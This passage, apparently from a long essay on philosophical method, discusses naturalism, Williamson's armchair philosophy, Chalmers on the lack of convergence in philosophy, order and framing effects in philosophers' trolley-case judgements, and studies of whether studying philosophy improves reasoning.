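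Quine (1969), in *Epistemology Naturalized*, applies these ideas to the theory of knowledge. Earlier empiricists had hoped to derive science from sense experience, or at least to translate it into statements about sense experience. Carnap came closest in 1928. Quine thinks even translation is impossible, because a single statement about a physical object usually implies no predictions on its own. He suggests studying how people actually get from patterns of light on the retina to a theory of a three-dimensional world. The theory of knowledge would then be part of psychology. Using psychology to justify science from scratch would be circular, but Quine has given up on that goal. He borrows Otto Neurath's image of a sailor who has to rebuild his boat while afloat in it.

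But psychology also explains how people come to have unreasonable beliefs. Jaegwon Kim objected that anyone who stops asking which reasons are good is no longer studying knowledge. Quine later answered that the theory of knowledge is a kind of engineering: if the aim is accurate prediction, science can find out which methods achieve it. That is a good answer when prediction is the aim, but people who ask what justice is aren't trying to predict anything.

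Hilary Kornblith takes naturalism further in *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature* (2002). He thinks philosophers should study knowledge itself, not our concept of knowledge. Geologists may start with the stones that people call "gold", but they find out what gold is by examining the stones. Similarly, biologists explain some animal behaviour by what the animals know, and Kornblith takes knowledge to be whatever state explains that behaviour, which is roughly true belief from a reliable source. On this view, the agreement that Smith doesn't know about the coins is at most a clue to what knowledge is. Kornblith could cite Einstein, since a widely shared concept of simultaneity turned out to be a poor guide to simultaneity. But his approach works only if there is something in nature to examine. There plausibly is for knowledge, but no study of animals will show whether Socrates should return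 the weapons.

### Science from the armchair

Williamson agrees with naturalists that philosophy is a science but denies that it is a natural science. He thinks naturalists overlook mathematics when they conclude, as they often do, that philosophers should leave the armchair. In his essay on armchair philosophy, he calls mathematics the most rigorous science, and mathematicians don't run experiments to prove their theorems.

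Williamson answers the objection that philosophers can rarely prove anything by arguing that proofs have to start from axioms, which mathematicians accept without proof. In 1907 Bertrand Russell argued that we tend to believe the axioms because we can see that their consequences are true. For instance, we are surer that 2 + 2 = 4 than of the principles from which Russell derived it. This kind of reasoning is called inference to the best explanation, and philosophers can use it too. It means accepting a theory because it explains many separate facts more simply than its rivals do.

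David Lewis's theory of possible worlds is a bold example. Lewis proposed that there are countless other universes, as real as ours. On his theory, "Henry VIII could have had a seventh wife" means that in at least one of these universes, someone very like Henry has seven wives. This one hypothesis accounts for possibility, necessity and counterfactuals, and Lewis thought that was a good reason to believe it, just as mathematicians have good reason to believe in sets. But Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report that only 4.6% of the philosophers who answered a question about possible worlds accept or lean towards concrete ones like Lewis's, while 54.8% favour abstract ones. Many philosophers thus want the benefits of the theory without the extra universes, and no observation shows whether that is possible.

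In areas such as ethics and the theory of knowledge, simple laws without exceptions are rare. Biologists have the same difficulty, so they often study a simplified imaginary system, or model. Williamson suggests that a biologist could find out why species don't have three sexes by inventing rules for three-sex reproduction and seeing what goes wrong.

Philosophers build models too. In a simplified version of one of Williamson's, you can judge the height of a distant tree only to within a metre, and you count only whole metres. You know something exactly when it holds for every height you can't rule out. If the tree is 10 metres tall, you can't rule out 9, 10 or 11, so you know that it is at least 9. But for all you know it is exactly 9. If it were, you couldn't rule out 8, so you wouldn't know that it was at least 9. Therefore you know that the tree is at least 9 metres tall, but you don't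 know that you know it. This is a problem for philosophers who think that anyone who knows something knows that she knows it. They can respond by rejecting the model's assumptions about what you can rule out.

L. A. Paul argued similarly in 2012 that metaphysicians, like scientists, build models and choose between them by how simple they are and how much they explain. Daniel Dennett thinks Williamson is mainly right about armchair philosophy, but stresses that the philosophers who do it need to know a lot about their subject. He compares them to theoretical physicists, who leave the experiments to others. Einstein fits this description, since he did no experiments for his 1905 paper but knew what experimenters had and hadn't found.

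### Weak convergence

Chalmers (2014) argues in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* that philosophers have not reached agreement on the big questions. If they use the methods of science, we might expect them to agree as scientists do. By Chalmers's count, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of the 23 problems David Hilbert listed in 1900, and partly solved seven. Philosophers have not universally agreed on an answer to any of the problems in Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy*, published in 1912.

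The best evidence about what philosophers believe comes from Bourget and Chalmers's 2020 survey. They invited 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. These are the shares who accept or lean towards each answer. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and those not counted here gave other answers.

| Question | Most popular answer | Main alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Can we know about a world outside our minds? | Yes, there is one and we can: 79.5% | Reality is mental: 6.6%; we can't know: 5.4% |
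| Is there a god? | No: 66.9% | Yes: 18.9% |
| Are there moral facts? | Yes: 62.1% | No: 26.1% |
| Do we have free will? | Yes, even if everything has prior causes: 59.2% | Yes, but only because not everything does: 18.8%; no: 11.2% |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes: 51.9% | No: 32.1% |
| Is naturalism right about philosophy? | Yes: 50.2% | No: 31.1% |
| What is the basis of ethics? | Good character: 37.0% | Duties: 32.1%; outcomes: 30.6% |

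Four in five respondents described themselves as analytic philosophers, the dominant tradition in English-speaking universities, and people who answer long surveys may be unusual. But a narrow sample should, if anything, make philosophers look more united than they are. Views also changed little between Bourget and Chalmers's smaller 2009 survey and the 2020 one. In comparable departments, support for the view that the mind is physical rose from 56.5% to 57.4%. Eleven years is a short time, though, and there is no such survey from a century earlier to compare with. Chalmers allows that there may have been modest convergence over two centuries.

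Philosophers agree more about smaller questions, especially about which theories are false. Chalmers's standard example is that knowledge is not just justified true belief. Yet 23.6% of the roughly 1,000 people who answered a question about the definition of knowledge accepted or leaned towards justified true belief, the definition that Gettier attacked.

Chalmers explains the disagreement partly by noting that opponents of a philosophical argument can nearly always reject a premise without giving up much. The presentist response to Einstein's result is an example. Presentists hold that only what is present exists. If observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events are present, and neither group is mistaken, it is hard to see how existence could depend on being present. This is among the strongest objections physics has produced to any philosophical theory. Yet presentists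 can answer that there is one true present, which no experiment detects. In the 2020 survey, 18.4% of those who answered the question favoured presentism. Another 17.0% thought that the past and present exist but the future doesn't, which also seems to require a single present.

On Quine's account, physicists could make the same move and keep absolute simultaneity. Most physicists find the consequences unacceptable, whereas philosophers more often accept the consequences of such moves. Quine might attribute this difference to philosophical beliefs being further from observation than most scientific ones. But much of mathematics is equally far from observation, as Chalmers points out, and mathematicians agree about their results. They have proofs from shared axioms, and philosophers rarely have anything comparable.

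### Do solved problems leave philosophy?

A popular reply is that philosophy's successes are hard to see because they become part of other fields. Physics, psychology, economics and linguistics all grew out of philosophy. Once people find a reliable way to answer a question, they stop calling it philosophical, so only unsettled questions remain philosophical. Simultaneity seems to fit this pattern, since students now learn about it in physics.

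The reply is partly right, because a list of today's philosophical problems is a biased record of what philosophical thinking has achieved. Chalmers tests the reply by starting the count later, in 1809 or 1909, when physics had already separated from philosophy. Several other fields separated after that, but he thinks they settled only a small fraction of the big questions philosophers were then asking. New sciences also tend to leave the original problem unsolved. Psychologists have learned a great deal about the mind without settling whether it is physical, and physicists revised the concept of simultaneity without settling whether the past exists.

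The reply also doesn't explain why these particular questions have remained unresolved for so long, and bad luck is unlikely to be the reason every time. But if the questions are unusually hard, their difficulty could account for the disagreement without any difference in the capacities people bring to them. So weak convergence is poor evidence for exceptionalism about capacities. It fits exceptionalism about method better, because philosophers seem to lack a way to make someone who is wrong give up their view.

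Williamson replies that critics are looking for the wrong kind of progress. Many scientists improve models instead of discovering universal laws, and philosophers' models of knowledge and meaning are far better than those of 1950. Computer scientists, economists and linguists now use some of these models. This is real progress, and Chalmers accepts that philosophers know much more than they used to. But someone can use the best available model of knowledge and still be wrong about free will. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) makes a recent version of the critics' complaint, observing that philosophers have adopted a scientific model of inquiry and publish more than ever, yet still don't converge on the big questions.

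### The same method with fewer checks

*Epistemic progress despite systematic disagreement* distinguishes pessimism about progress from pessimism about reliability. A pessimist about progress thinks that philosophers as a group have got little closer to the truth. A pessimist about reliability goes further and argues that so much disagreement means many philosophers must be unreliable, and that since we can't tell which ones, no philosophical judgement is justified.

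In the survey, about two-thirds of those who answered the question about the basis of ethics chose exactly one of the three theories. If the theories are incompatible, at most 38% of these people can be right, and only if the most popular theory is true. Some of them could still be reliable, because a minority could have good arguments that the others fail to appreciate. Chalmers thinks a good argument can sometimes give a person knowledge even when her peers reject it. But outsiders can't simply pick a philosopher and trust her as they would a chemist.

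Philosophers and scientists could reason in exactly the same way and still differ greatly in how often they are right. Scientific reasoning is reliable partly because other people can test its conclusions. If Einstein had been wrong about moving clocks, experiments could have revealed the error even if he never noticed it, but nothing comparable will reveal whether presentists are mistaken.

If philosophy is continuous with science, an AI system that could do what Einstein did in 1905 would have much of the skill that philosophers need. It could notice that a familiar word has no clear meaning in an unfamiliar case, propose a definition and work out the consequences. But its successes in physics would be weak evidence that its views about free will were true. Experiments would have corrected its physics, and nobody has a formal model of good philosophical method that could correct its philosophy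 in the same way.

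## Philosophers on trolley cases: skill without feedback

Philosophers can't test their verdicts about imaginary cases by experiment, but they get years of practice, and many think that practice makes their verdicts more trustworthy than other people's. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this idea in two large studies of moral judgement.

### Switch and Push

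The trolley problem grew out of a 1967 paper by Philippa Foot. A runaway railway car is about to kill five people. In one version, Switch, you can divert the car onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, Push, you can stop it only by pushing a heavy man into its path, which will kill him. Most people accept diverting the car but not pushing the man.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave both versions to professional philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside universities. Participants rated each action on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. Some saw Switch first and others saw Push first. The order of two questions has no bearing on whether it is right to kill one person to save five, so a skilled judge should presumably ignore it. These are the shares who gave both actions the same rating:

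| Group | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| People outside universities | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics | 50% | 75% |

People who saw Push first usually condemned it, and then rated Switch lower to match. People who saw Switch first usually accepted it, but they still didn't accept Push. Philosophers shifted slightly more than the other groups, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found similar effects with other pairs of cases. In one pair, a drunk driver hits either a tree or a girl. In another, someone either snatches a drowning person's life vest or fails to offer his own.

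### From verdicts to principles

Many philosophers explain the difference between Switch and Push by the doctrine of double effect, according to which harming someone as a means to a good result is worse than harming them as a foreseen side effect. The heavy man's death is the means of stopping the car, while the death on the side track is a side effect.

At the end of the questionnaire, after everyone had read the same cases, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether killing one person as a means of saving several is better than, worse than or the same as killing one as a side effect. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of the philosophers who saw Switch before Push endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. The order of the drunk-driving pair also affected their answers. When the order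 of both pairs encouraged philosophers to treat the paired cases differently, 70% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28% when it encouraged them to treat the cases alike. Among PhDs with a background in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%.

Schwitzgebel concludes that in cases like these, philosophical skill is largely skill in finding principles to justify verdicts that people have already reached. Jeremy Pierce, a reader, objected that this is a perfectly good way to find principles, because a philosopher who wants to know what matters morally should start from her judgements about cases and ask what would explain them. Schwitzgebel replied that the order of the questions had influenced the judgements, and that no philosopher would accept that order as a reason for a verdict. His reply seems right. Reflective equilibrium can correct a bad verdict that conflicts with enough good ones,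 but here philosophers may have reasoned carefully from a mistaken verdict about one railway case to a mistaken general principle.

The evidence about principles, however, is weaker than the evidence about cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's second study, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), found that philosophers endorsed double effect at almost the same rate whether they saw Switch first (59%) or second (62%). But only 66 philosophers had answered under conditions close to those of the first study, too few to show that the earlier result was a fluke.

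### Fifteen seconds to think

The second study had 497 participants with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of all participants read instructions to consider arguments on both sides, variants of each case and other ways of describing it. They then had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, with a median of 98 seconds instead of 49 on the first case. They were also less likely to rate the two trolley cases alike (39% against 54%), so the instructions affected their answers, but the order effect was no smaller.

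Some participants saw Push, and others saw a version in which a lever drops the man through a trapdoor. Across all participants, 24% rated Push and Switch alike when Switch came first, and 45% did when it came second. For the trapdoor version, the figures were 46% and 70%. The average rating of Switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. Since 4 meant "neither good nor bad", the rating moved from slightly good to slightly bad. Order affected philosophers slightly less than other academics, but the difference could have been chance, and the study was large enough that it would very probably have detected even a modest advantage.

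Specialists did no better. Among professors who specialised in ethics, the share who rated the two cases alike rose from 26% to 56% when Switch came second. Among the remaining philosophers, it rose from 42% to 52%. The larger shift among specialists may also be due to chance, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if expertise helped. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about the trolley problem shifted as much as those who didn't.

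Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tested a well-known effect of wording. In their scenario, an unusual disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One programme would save 200 of them, and another has a one in four chance of saving everyone and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Some participants read how many people would be saved under each programme, and others read how many would die. In the first case they saw, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the description mentioned lives saved, and 79% when it mentioned deaths. For other academics, the figures were 43% and 83%. Most of the philosophers already knew about this effect, and some considered themselves experts on it.

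Some of these shifts may be reasonable. David Mandel suggests that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe programme look better when the description mentions saving. But the wording should then have had the same effect on answers to the second case people saw, and those answers instead moved towards their first ones.

The order of the trolley cases might also matter for a good reason, because people can learn something about one case from another. As a reader of Schwitzgebel's *Professional Philosophers’ Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects* (2014) pointed out, Judith Jarvis Thomson, who made the trolley problem famous, changed her verdict on Switch in 2008, after more than twenty years. She now thought that if you would not divert the car onto yourself, you may not divert it onto somebody else. Ezio Di Nucci found that people who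 first consider sacrificing themselves in this way no longer tend to accept Switch. They may have noticed what Thomson noticed. Such learning is a good explanation of why a newcomer might change her mind about Switch after seeing Push. But 77% of the philosophers in the second study already knew about trolley problems and double effect, so they had little to learn from Push, and the order affected them just as much.

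### When practice improves intuition

A psychological theory of intuitive skill may explain these results. Daniel Kahneman, who had long documented errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who admired the quick decisions of firefighters, expected to disagree when they wrote a paper together, but they mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) treats skilled intuition as recognition. For example, nurses in a ward for newborn babies could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before its blood tests came back positive. They had learned the signs from earlier babies, although at first they couldn't describe them.

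Kahneman and Klein think intuitive skill requires two conditions:

1. The environment must be regular enough that the signs a person can notice reliably go with what she is trying to judge.
2. She must have an adequate opportunity to learn these regularities, through long practice with quick and unequivocal feedback.

Stock picking fails the first condition because a stock's price already reflects any useful public information. Feedback can also be misleading. One doctor in the early twentieth century had a remarkable record of predicting which patients would develop typhoid, but he was infecting them by feeling their tongues to check his hunches without washing his hands between patients.

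Confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has the skill. As a young man, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that his predictions were nearly worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argues that psychologists had disagreed about experts because they had studied different fields. Chess masters, astronomers and livestock judges perform well, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and court judges often don't. Experts tend to do better when they judge things instead of people's behaviour, repeatedly face similar tasks, and get feedback. Nurses and doctors belong in both groups, because they are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Kahneman and Klein think this mix is usual. Weather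 forecasters, for instance, are better at predicting rain than hail.

Philosophers who judge moral cases may partly meet the first condition. If there are moral truths, they presumably depend on things people can notice, such as who dies and who consented. These features also tend to go together in everyday life. Someone who shoves a stranger usually means him harm and hardly ever saves five lives. But philosophers design cases to separate such features, so a sign that is reliable in ordinary situations may be useless in a trolley case.

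Philosophers also have long practice, though much of it is with the same famous examples. A chess master, by comparison, can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. A trolley case does not change while a philosopher thinks about it, which Shanteau counts as an advantage.

The main problem is that philosophers don't find out whether their verdicts on trolley cases are right. A chess player who makes a bad move soon loses a piece, but no later event shows a philosopher that it was wrong to divert the trolley. She can learn at once that her colleagues disagree, but this doesn't show who is mistaken. Schmittat and Burgmer (2020), in *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise*, conclude that moral expertise is unlikely to develop to a high standard without accurate feedback.

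This would explain why philosophers did about as well as everyone else. Children learn that they have hurt someone when the other child cries, and adults learn it when a friend stops calling. Philosophers get this feedback like anyone else, but their professional training adds little feedback about which verdicts are right. If this explanation is right, they use the same capacity as other people, as anti-exceptionalists believe, but have not had the kind of practice that would improve it.

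### The expertise defence

Philosophers first responded to surveys of the public with the expertise defence, which holds that laypeople's mistakes about cases don't show that trained philosophers make the same ones. In *Are philosophers expert intuiters?*, Weinberg, Gonnerman and colleagues (2010) asked for evidence that training improves people's judgements about cases. They considered several ways it might do so, such as giving philosophers more know-how with hypothetical situations, and found no good reason to believe that any of them works.

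Williamson replied in 2011 that the burden of proof lies with the critics. They accept that training makes philosophers better at assessing arguments and reading texts closely, and he thought they had given no reason to trust trained philosophers less when they judge cases. The point about feedback is such a reason, since a student soon learns that she has misread a paragraph if her teacher can point to the sentence she overlooked. It is also unclear how to settle who has the burden of proof. Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Burden of Proof in Philosophy*, looks to the law and considers rules based on the form of a claim, how strongly people believe it and the consequences, but finds that none of them works for philosophy.

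Testing philosophers directly is more useful, and most of the early tests counted against the defence. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) found that philosophers' moral judgements depended on whether a story was about themselves or someone else. The effect was about as large as in other people but went in the opposite direction. In another experiment, the smell of a cleaning product influenced philosophers about as much as others, again in the opposite direction. In *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011) tested people's knowledge of the free will debate and found that extraversion still helped to predict the experts' judgements about freedom and responsibility.

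Some later results are more favourable. In 2016, Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann asked specialists in the theory of knowledge and laypeople about imaginary cases, and the specialists did better in some respects. But they tended to say that a person who happens to be looking at the only real barn in an area full of fakes knows that it is a barn, while the usual view in print is that she doesn't. Perhaps the published consensus doesn't reflect what most specialists think. In 2022, Horvath and Wiegmann tested ethicists and laypeople for five known biases, a study they discuss in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous. The ethicists showed some of the biases too, but had a slight advantage in some cases.

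Other researchers have tested how philosophers understand words. Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases* describes an experiment in which professional philosophers were better than psychology students at suppressing irrelevant inferences, such as inferring from "I see your point" that there is a visible point in front of the speaker. But they were just as prone to a related bias, in which a word's most prominent sense influences how people understand it even where that sense doesn't fit. Daily Nous' *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One's Intuitions?* discusses a study of students that found no sign that philosophy gave them a special skill. A critic objected that both groups had studied some philosophy and neither contained experts, so the study provides little evidence about professionals.

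Egler and Ross (2018), in *Philosophical expertise under the microscope*, think a more precise account of philosophical expertise can partly vindicate the defence. Buckwalter, in *Intuition Fail*, points out that genuine experts in other fields also have biases and blind spots. Being open to framing effects doesn't show that someone has no expertise. In one study, intelligence analysts were more likely than students to be influenced by the wording of the disease problem, though they presumably know more about intelligence work. But the expertise defence needs philosophers to be better at judging cases, not just experts at something, and so far the evidence for that is a small advantage on some tests.

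### What philosophers have instead of outcomes

Philosophers can find mistakes in an argument about the trolley problem without knowing the right answer to it. Suppose a student argues that it is wrong to use someone's death as a means, that diverting the trolley doesn't do this, and that diverting it is therefore permissible. Her teacher can reply that a drunk driver who kills a pedestrian doesn't use the death as a means either, but still acts wrongly. The student sees at once that her conclusion doesn't follow.

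This kind of practice seems to meet both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Invalid arguments come in recurring forms, and a clear counterexample exposes one within a minute. When an argument is formal enough, a proof can settle it, as with Lewis's result about conditionals. As one would expect, mathematicians are on Shanteau's list of good performers.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite evidence that philosophers are better at some tasks with checkable answers. For example, philosophers do unusually well on puzzles like this one: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, so how much does the ball cost? Most people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. In another study, philosophy graduate students were much better at evaluating arguments and evidence than comparison groups that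 included schoolteachers. People who choose philosophy may have been good at these things already, so the results don't show that training caused the difference.

The student's first premise is much harder to check. She can ask whether it is wrong to use someone's death as a means in other cases, such as when a surgeon kills one patient to give organs to five others. Most people think that is wrong, which supports the premise. But this test relies on her verdict about the surgeon, and if that verdict depends on which case she heard first, so does the result. A counterexample shows only that a principle and a verdict can't both be right. Drunk driving makes a good counterexample because everyone is sure of the verdict, but philosophers have few equally secure verdicts on the questions they disagree about. AI developers who rely on verifiable rewards face the same difficulty.

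Referees and teachers help with premises, but they have the same problem. A referee may take months to reply. She can explain an objection the author missed, but if she just finds a premise implausible, the author learns only that one more person disagrees. If teachers reward students who share the standard verdicts and discourage those who don't, the next generation will agree with them, and the teachers may take the agreement they helped produce as evidence that they were right.

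The philosopher Michael Otsuka suspects that an order effect may have influenced the whole profession's judgments. Thomson's Loop case is like Switch, except that the side track curves back towards the five, so the car would kill them if the one person's body didn't stop it. Many philosophers accept diverting the car here, even though the one person's death is now a means of saving the five. Otsuka points out that they first met Loop alongside Switch. In an informal test of one class, he gave students who had not yet heard of Switch a case like Push and then a looping case. By a show of hands, most of those with an opinion rejected diverting the car in the looping case. Schwitzgebel and Cushman took a preliminary look at published papers and saw no strong relation between the order in which authors present trolley cases and the views they defend.

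Philosophers could at least check their own consistency, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The researcher built a statistical model of how each clinician weighed the test scores. On new patients, the models were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because a model, unlike a person, applies the same weights every time. A philosopher could judge Switch and Push in one order, return to them in the other order a few months later, and give less weight to any verdict that had changed. This would remove some of the effect of order, but it couldn't show her which stable verdicts were true, since someone who always accepted diverting the car and someone who always rejected it would both pass the check.

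## Philosophy students' test scores: skill and general ability

Question order swayed philosophers as much as other academics in the trolley studies, but philosophers do better than most people on reasoning tests with known answers. Anti-exceptionalists about capacities would expect people who are good at philosophy to be good at other kinds of reasoning too, and practice at one might improve the other. Much of the evidence on both points comes from the United States, where many students take standardised tests before and after college.

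### Machines and widgets

The puzzle about the bat and the ball comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test, three questions that Shane Frederick published in 2005. Another question is how long 100 machines would take to make 100 widgets if 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets. The answer is 5 minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time, but many people immediately think of 100 minutes. The arithmetic is easy, and the test is supposed to measure whether people check the first answer that occurs to them.

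In 2010 Jonathan Livengood and colleagues reported that people with more training in philosophy tended to do better on the test. *Great Minds Do Not Think Alike* (Byrd, 2022) gives scores for 594 people, a little over half of whom had a PhD in philosophy or were working towards one. They averaged 2.34 correct answers out of 3. In earlier research, Yale students had averaged 1.98, workers on an online platform 1.39, and residents of New Haven 1.01. However, 28% of Byrd's participants said they had seen the questions before, which gave them an advantage. In a later study of 705 people, Byrd added 14 less familiar puzzles, most of them not mathematical. People with philosophical training still did better, and among those with graduate training, people who had studied philosophy longer tended to score higher.

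People who score well on the mathematical puzzles may just be good at maths. Byrd notes in *Reflective Reasoning & Philosophy* that some researchers could not distinguish scores on these puzzles from scores on general maths tests. But when researchers recorded people thinking aloud about non-mathematical puzzles, the best predictor of success was whether they stopped to reconsider their first answer.

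This habit seems to lead people to philosophy more than philosophy produces it. Prinzing and Vazquez (2024), in *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?*, gave four similar puzzles to 157 students in the first week of an introductory philosophy course at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. One puzzle asks what place you are in if you overtake the runner in second place; the answer is second, not first. The students gave more correct answers than every group of American adults in the comparison, including people with graduate degrees. Chapel Hill is a selective university, though, so some of the gap may be unrelated to an interest in philosophy.

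Prinzing and Vazquez also reanalysed Byrd's later data. Among people with less education, those who had studied philosophy scored much higher on reflection and logic than those who hadn't. Among people with doctorates or professional degrees, there was no difference, because nearly everyone scored close to the maximum. Yet presumably few of the doctors in this group could write a good paper on free will. The tests therefore measure something that philosophers share with other highly educated people, but not what makes philosophers better at philosophy.

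### Before and after a degree

*Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers* (Prinzing and Vazquez, 2025) used a much larger dataset to separate the effect of studying philosophy from the effect of who chooses it. Between 1990 and 2019, 649,511 students at 804 American colleges and universities, including 4,843 philosophy majors, filled in surveys at the start of their first year and the end of their last. New students reported their scores on the SAT, a test for college applicants. Those who graduated between 1994 and 2004 also reported any scores they had on the GRE, a test for graduate school, and the LSAT, a test for law school that mostly measures logical reasoning. Students who graduated from 2010 onwards instead rated themselves on "Habits of Mind", such as curiosity and rigour, and on "Pluralistic Orientation", which is roughly open-mindedness.

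More able students were more likely to choose philosophy. Students who scored one standard deviation (a measure of how spread out scores are) higher on the verbal part of the SAT had 57% greater odds of majoring in it. The same difference in score raised the odds by 34% for Habits of Mind and 13% for Pluralistic Orientation, while maths scores made no clear difference. Comparing philosophy graduates with other graduates would therefore make philosophy look beneficial even if students learned nothing from it.

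To deal with this, Prinzing and Vazquez adjusted for scores at entry. Suppose philosophy majors do well on the GRE only because they arrive with better verbal skills. Then a philosophy major and a history major who arrived with the same SAT scores should, on average, leave with the same GRE scores. The statistical model in effect makes this comparison at every level of SAT score. It also removes much of the influence of good schools and educated parents, since these had already affected students' scores when they arrived. After the adjustment, philosophy majors still did better on four of the five measures:

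| Measure at graduation | Philosophy majors' advantage | In standard deviations | Rank among majors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRE Verbal | 33 points (573 against 540, out of 800) | 0.48 | 1st of 57 |
| LSAT | 2 points (157 against 155, out of 180) | 0.35 | 1st of 57 |
| GRE Quantitative | No significant difference | n/a | 30th of 57 |
| Habits of Mind | Higher self-ratings | 0.24 | 1st of 62 |
| Pluralistic Orientation | Higher self-ratings | 0.21 | 6th of 62 |

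By the usual convention, philosophy majors' advantage on the GRE Verbal is medium-sized and their advantages in self-ratings are small. If scores follow a bell curve, the GRE Verbal gap of 0.48 standard deviations puts the average philosophy major above about 68% of comparable students in other subjects.

Most students never take the GRE or LSAT, so philosophy would also look too good if only its best students took these tests while both strong and average students in other subjects did. In that case, high SAT scores should be a stronger predictor of taking the tests among philosophy majors than among other students. Prinzing and Vazquez found no sign of this.

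### What the adjustment leaves out

Prinzing and Vazquez point out that the SAT has no section on logic, so students with the same SAT scores may start college with different logical skills. If those with better skills tend to choose philosophy, they will do better on the LSAT whether or not their courses taught them anything. Giving students the same logic test at the beginning and end of college would help settle whether the courses improve these skills.

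Students may also improve at different rates whatever they study. A student who reads difficult books for pleasure will probably gain more verbal skill in four years than one who doesn't. Curious students were more likely to choose philosophy, but Prinzing and Vazquez could not adjust the GRE and LSAT scores for curiosity because the students who reported those scores had never answered the questions about it. They ran a second analysis that adjusted for students' family background, religion, politics and confidence in their academic abilities, and the results were almost the same.

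Another weakness of the self-ratings is that philosophy students learn that good thinkers question their assumptions, so they may become more likely to say they do so without doing it more often. The American Philosophical Association, which advertises philosophy majors' high test scores, helped pay for the research, as Vazquez and Prinzing (2025) disclose in a popular article with the same title. This funding is a reason to want other researchers to repeat the study, but it isn't enough to reject the results.

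The gap in verbal scores is large enough that studying philosophy probably explains some of it, but nobody knows how much. The benefit also seems narrow. Philosophy majors did better at reading difficult prose and judging whether a conclusion follows, both of which they practise constantly, but they did no better at maths. This counts against the idea that philosophy improves all reasoning, though the comparison group included physicists and engineers, who had practised maths for four years.

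### Training that carries over

The benefits of education are often narrow, as when people who learn to solve maths problems get better at little else. Prinzing and Vazquez's 2024 review reports that an analysis of 52 studies did not find that philosophy courses improved critical thinking more than other courses did. Results for children are mixed. A British study of more than 2,000 primary school pupils found that philosophy lessons slightly improved their reading, maths and reasoning, but a larger and more rigorous study found no significant effect.

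Argument mapping looks more promising. Students draw an argument as a branching diagram, with the conclusion at the top and the reasons below, so they can see which claims support which. In 2018 Simon Cullen and colleagues compared students in a philosophy course that used argument mapping with students who had wanted to take the course but couldn't enrol. After a semester, those who took it had improved much more on logic puzzles, and independent judges gave their final papers higher marks for clarity, structure and understanding of the arguments. This is probably the best evidence in the review that the same training can improve both general reasoning and philosophical writing. But students usually make the maps in groups, and people reason better in groups anyway. In another study, students who were already good at critical thinking got worse at it during a course that used argument mapping.

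Philosophy courses can also change what students believe. Kerem Oktar and colleagues asked 137 students in an introductory ethics course and 62 psychology students for their views on 12 controversial questions, such as whether it is permissible to eat meat. Over a semester, the ethics students changed their views more than the psychology students did, and came to rely less on intuition and emotion. The study could not show whether their new views were closer to the truth.

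Nearly all of this research is about whether philosophy improves other kinds of reasoning. The hope that generally capable AI systems will become good philosophers by default depends on transfer in the opposite direction, from other kinds of reasoning to philosophy. The large American study provides little evidence on this, because SAT scores predicted which students would choose philosophy, but nobody measured how good those students became at it.

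### Cryptographers

Wei Dai, who doubts that philosophy has an explicit method, began his career in cryptography, the design of methods for keeping information secure. When someone suggested in an online discussion that intelligence and careful thinking might explain success in both science and philosophy, he replied that many cryptographers are highly intelligent and careful, since they could hardly survive in the field otherwise, but that most of them, as far as he can tell, are not particularly good philosophers. He added that many people were much better than he was at technical work but much worse at philosophy, or at least showed little interest in it. He guessed that philosophers also need good philosophical intuitions, starting with the intuition that philosophy matters.

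The difference in interest could explain much of this by itself. Most cryptographers who haven't spent years on philosophy will be bad at it, just as most philosophers are bad at cryptography. Temperament may matter too. Someone who likes problems where a mistake is undeniable once pointed out may find philosophy frustrating and give it up. And since nearly all cryptographers are very able, differences in ability can't explain much of the variation in their philosophical skill, even if ability matters a great deal in the general population. Similarly, height is a huge advantage in basketball but a poor guide to which professional player is best.

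The observation is also anecdotal, since Wei Dai did not count or test anyone and relied on his own judgement of who is good at philosophy. He suggests that a lack of interest in philosophy is itself a major philosophical error, so a cryptographer who prefers cryptography would count as a worse philosopher for that reason alone.

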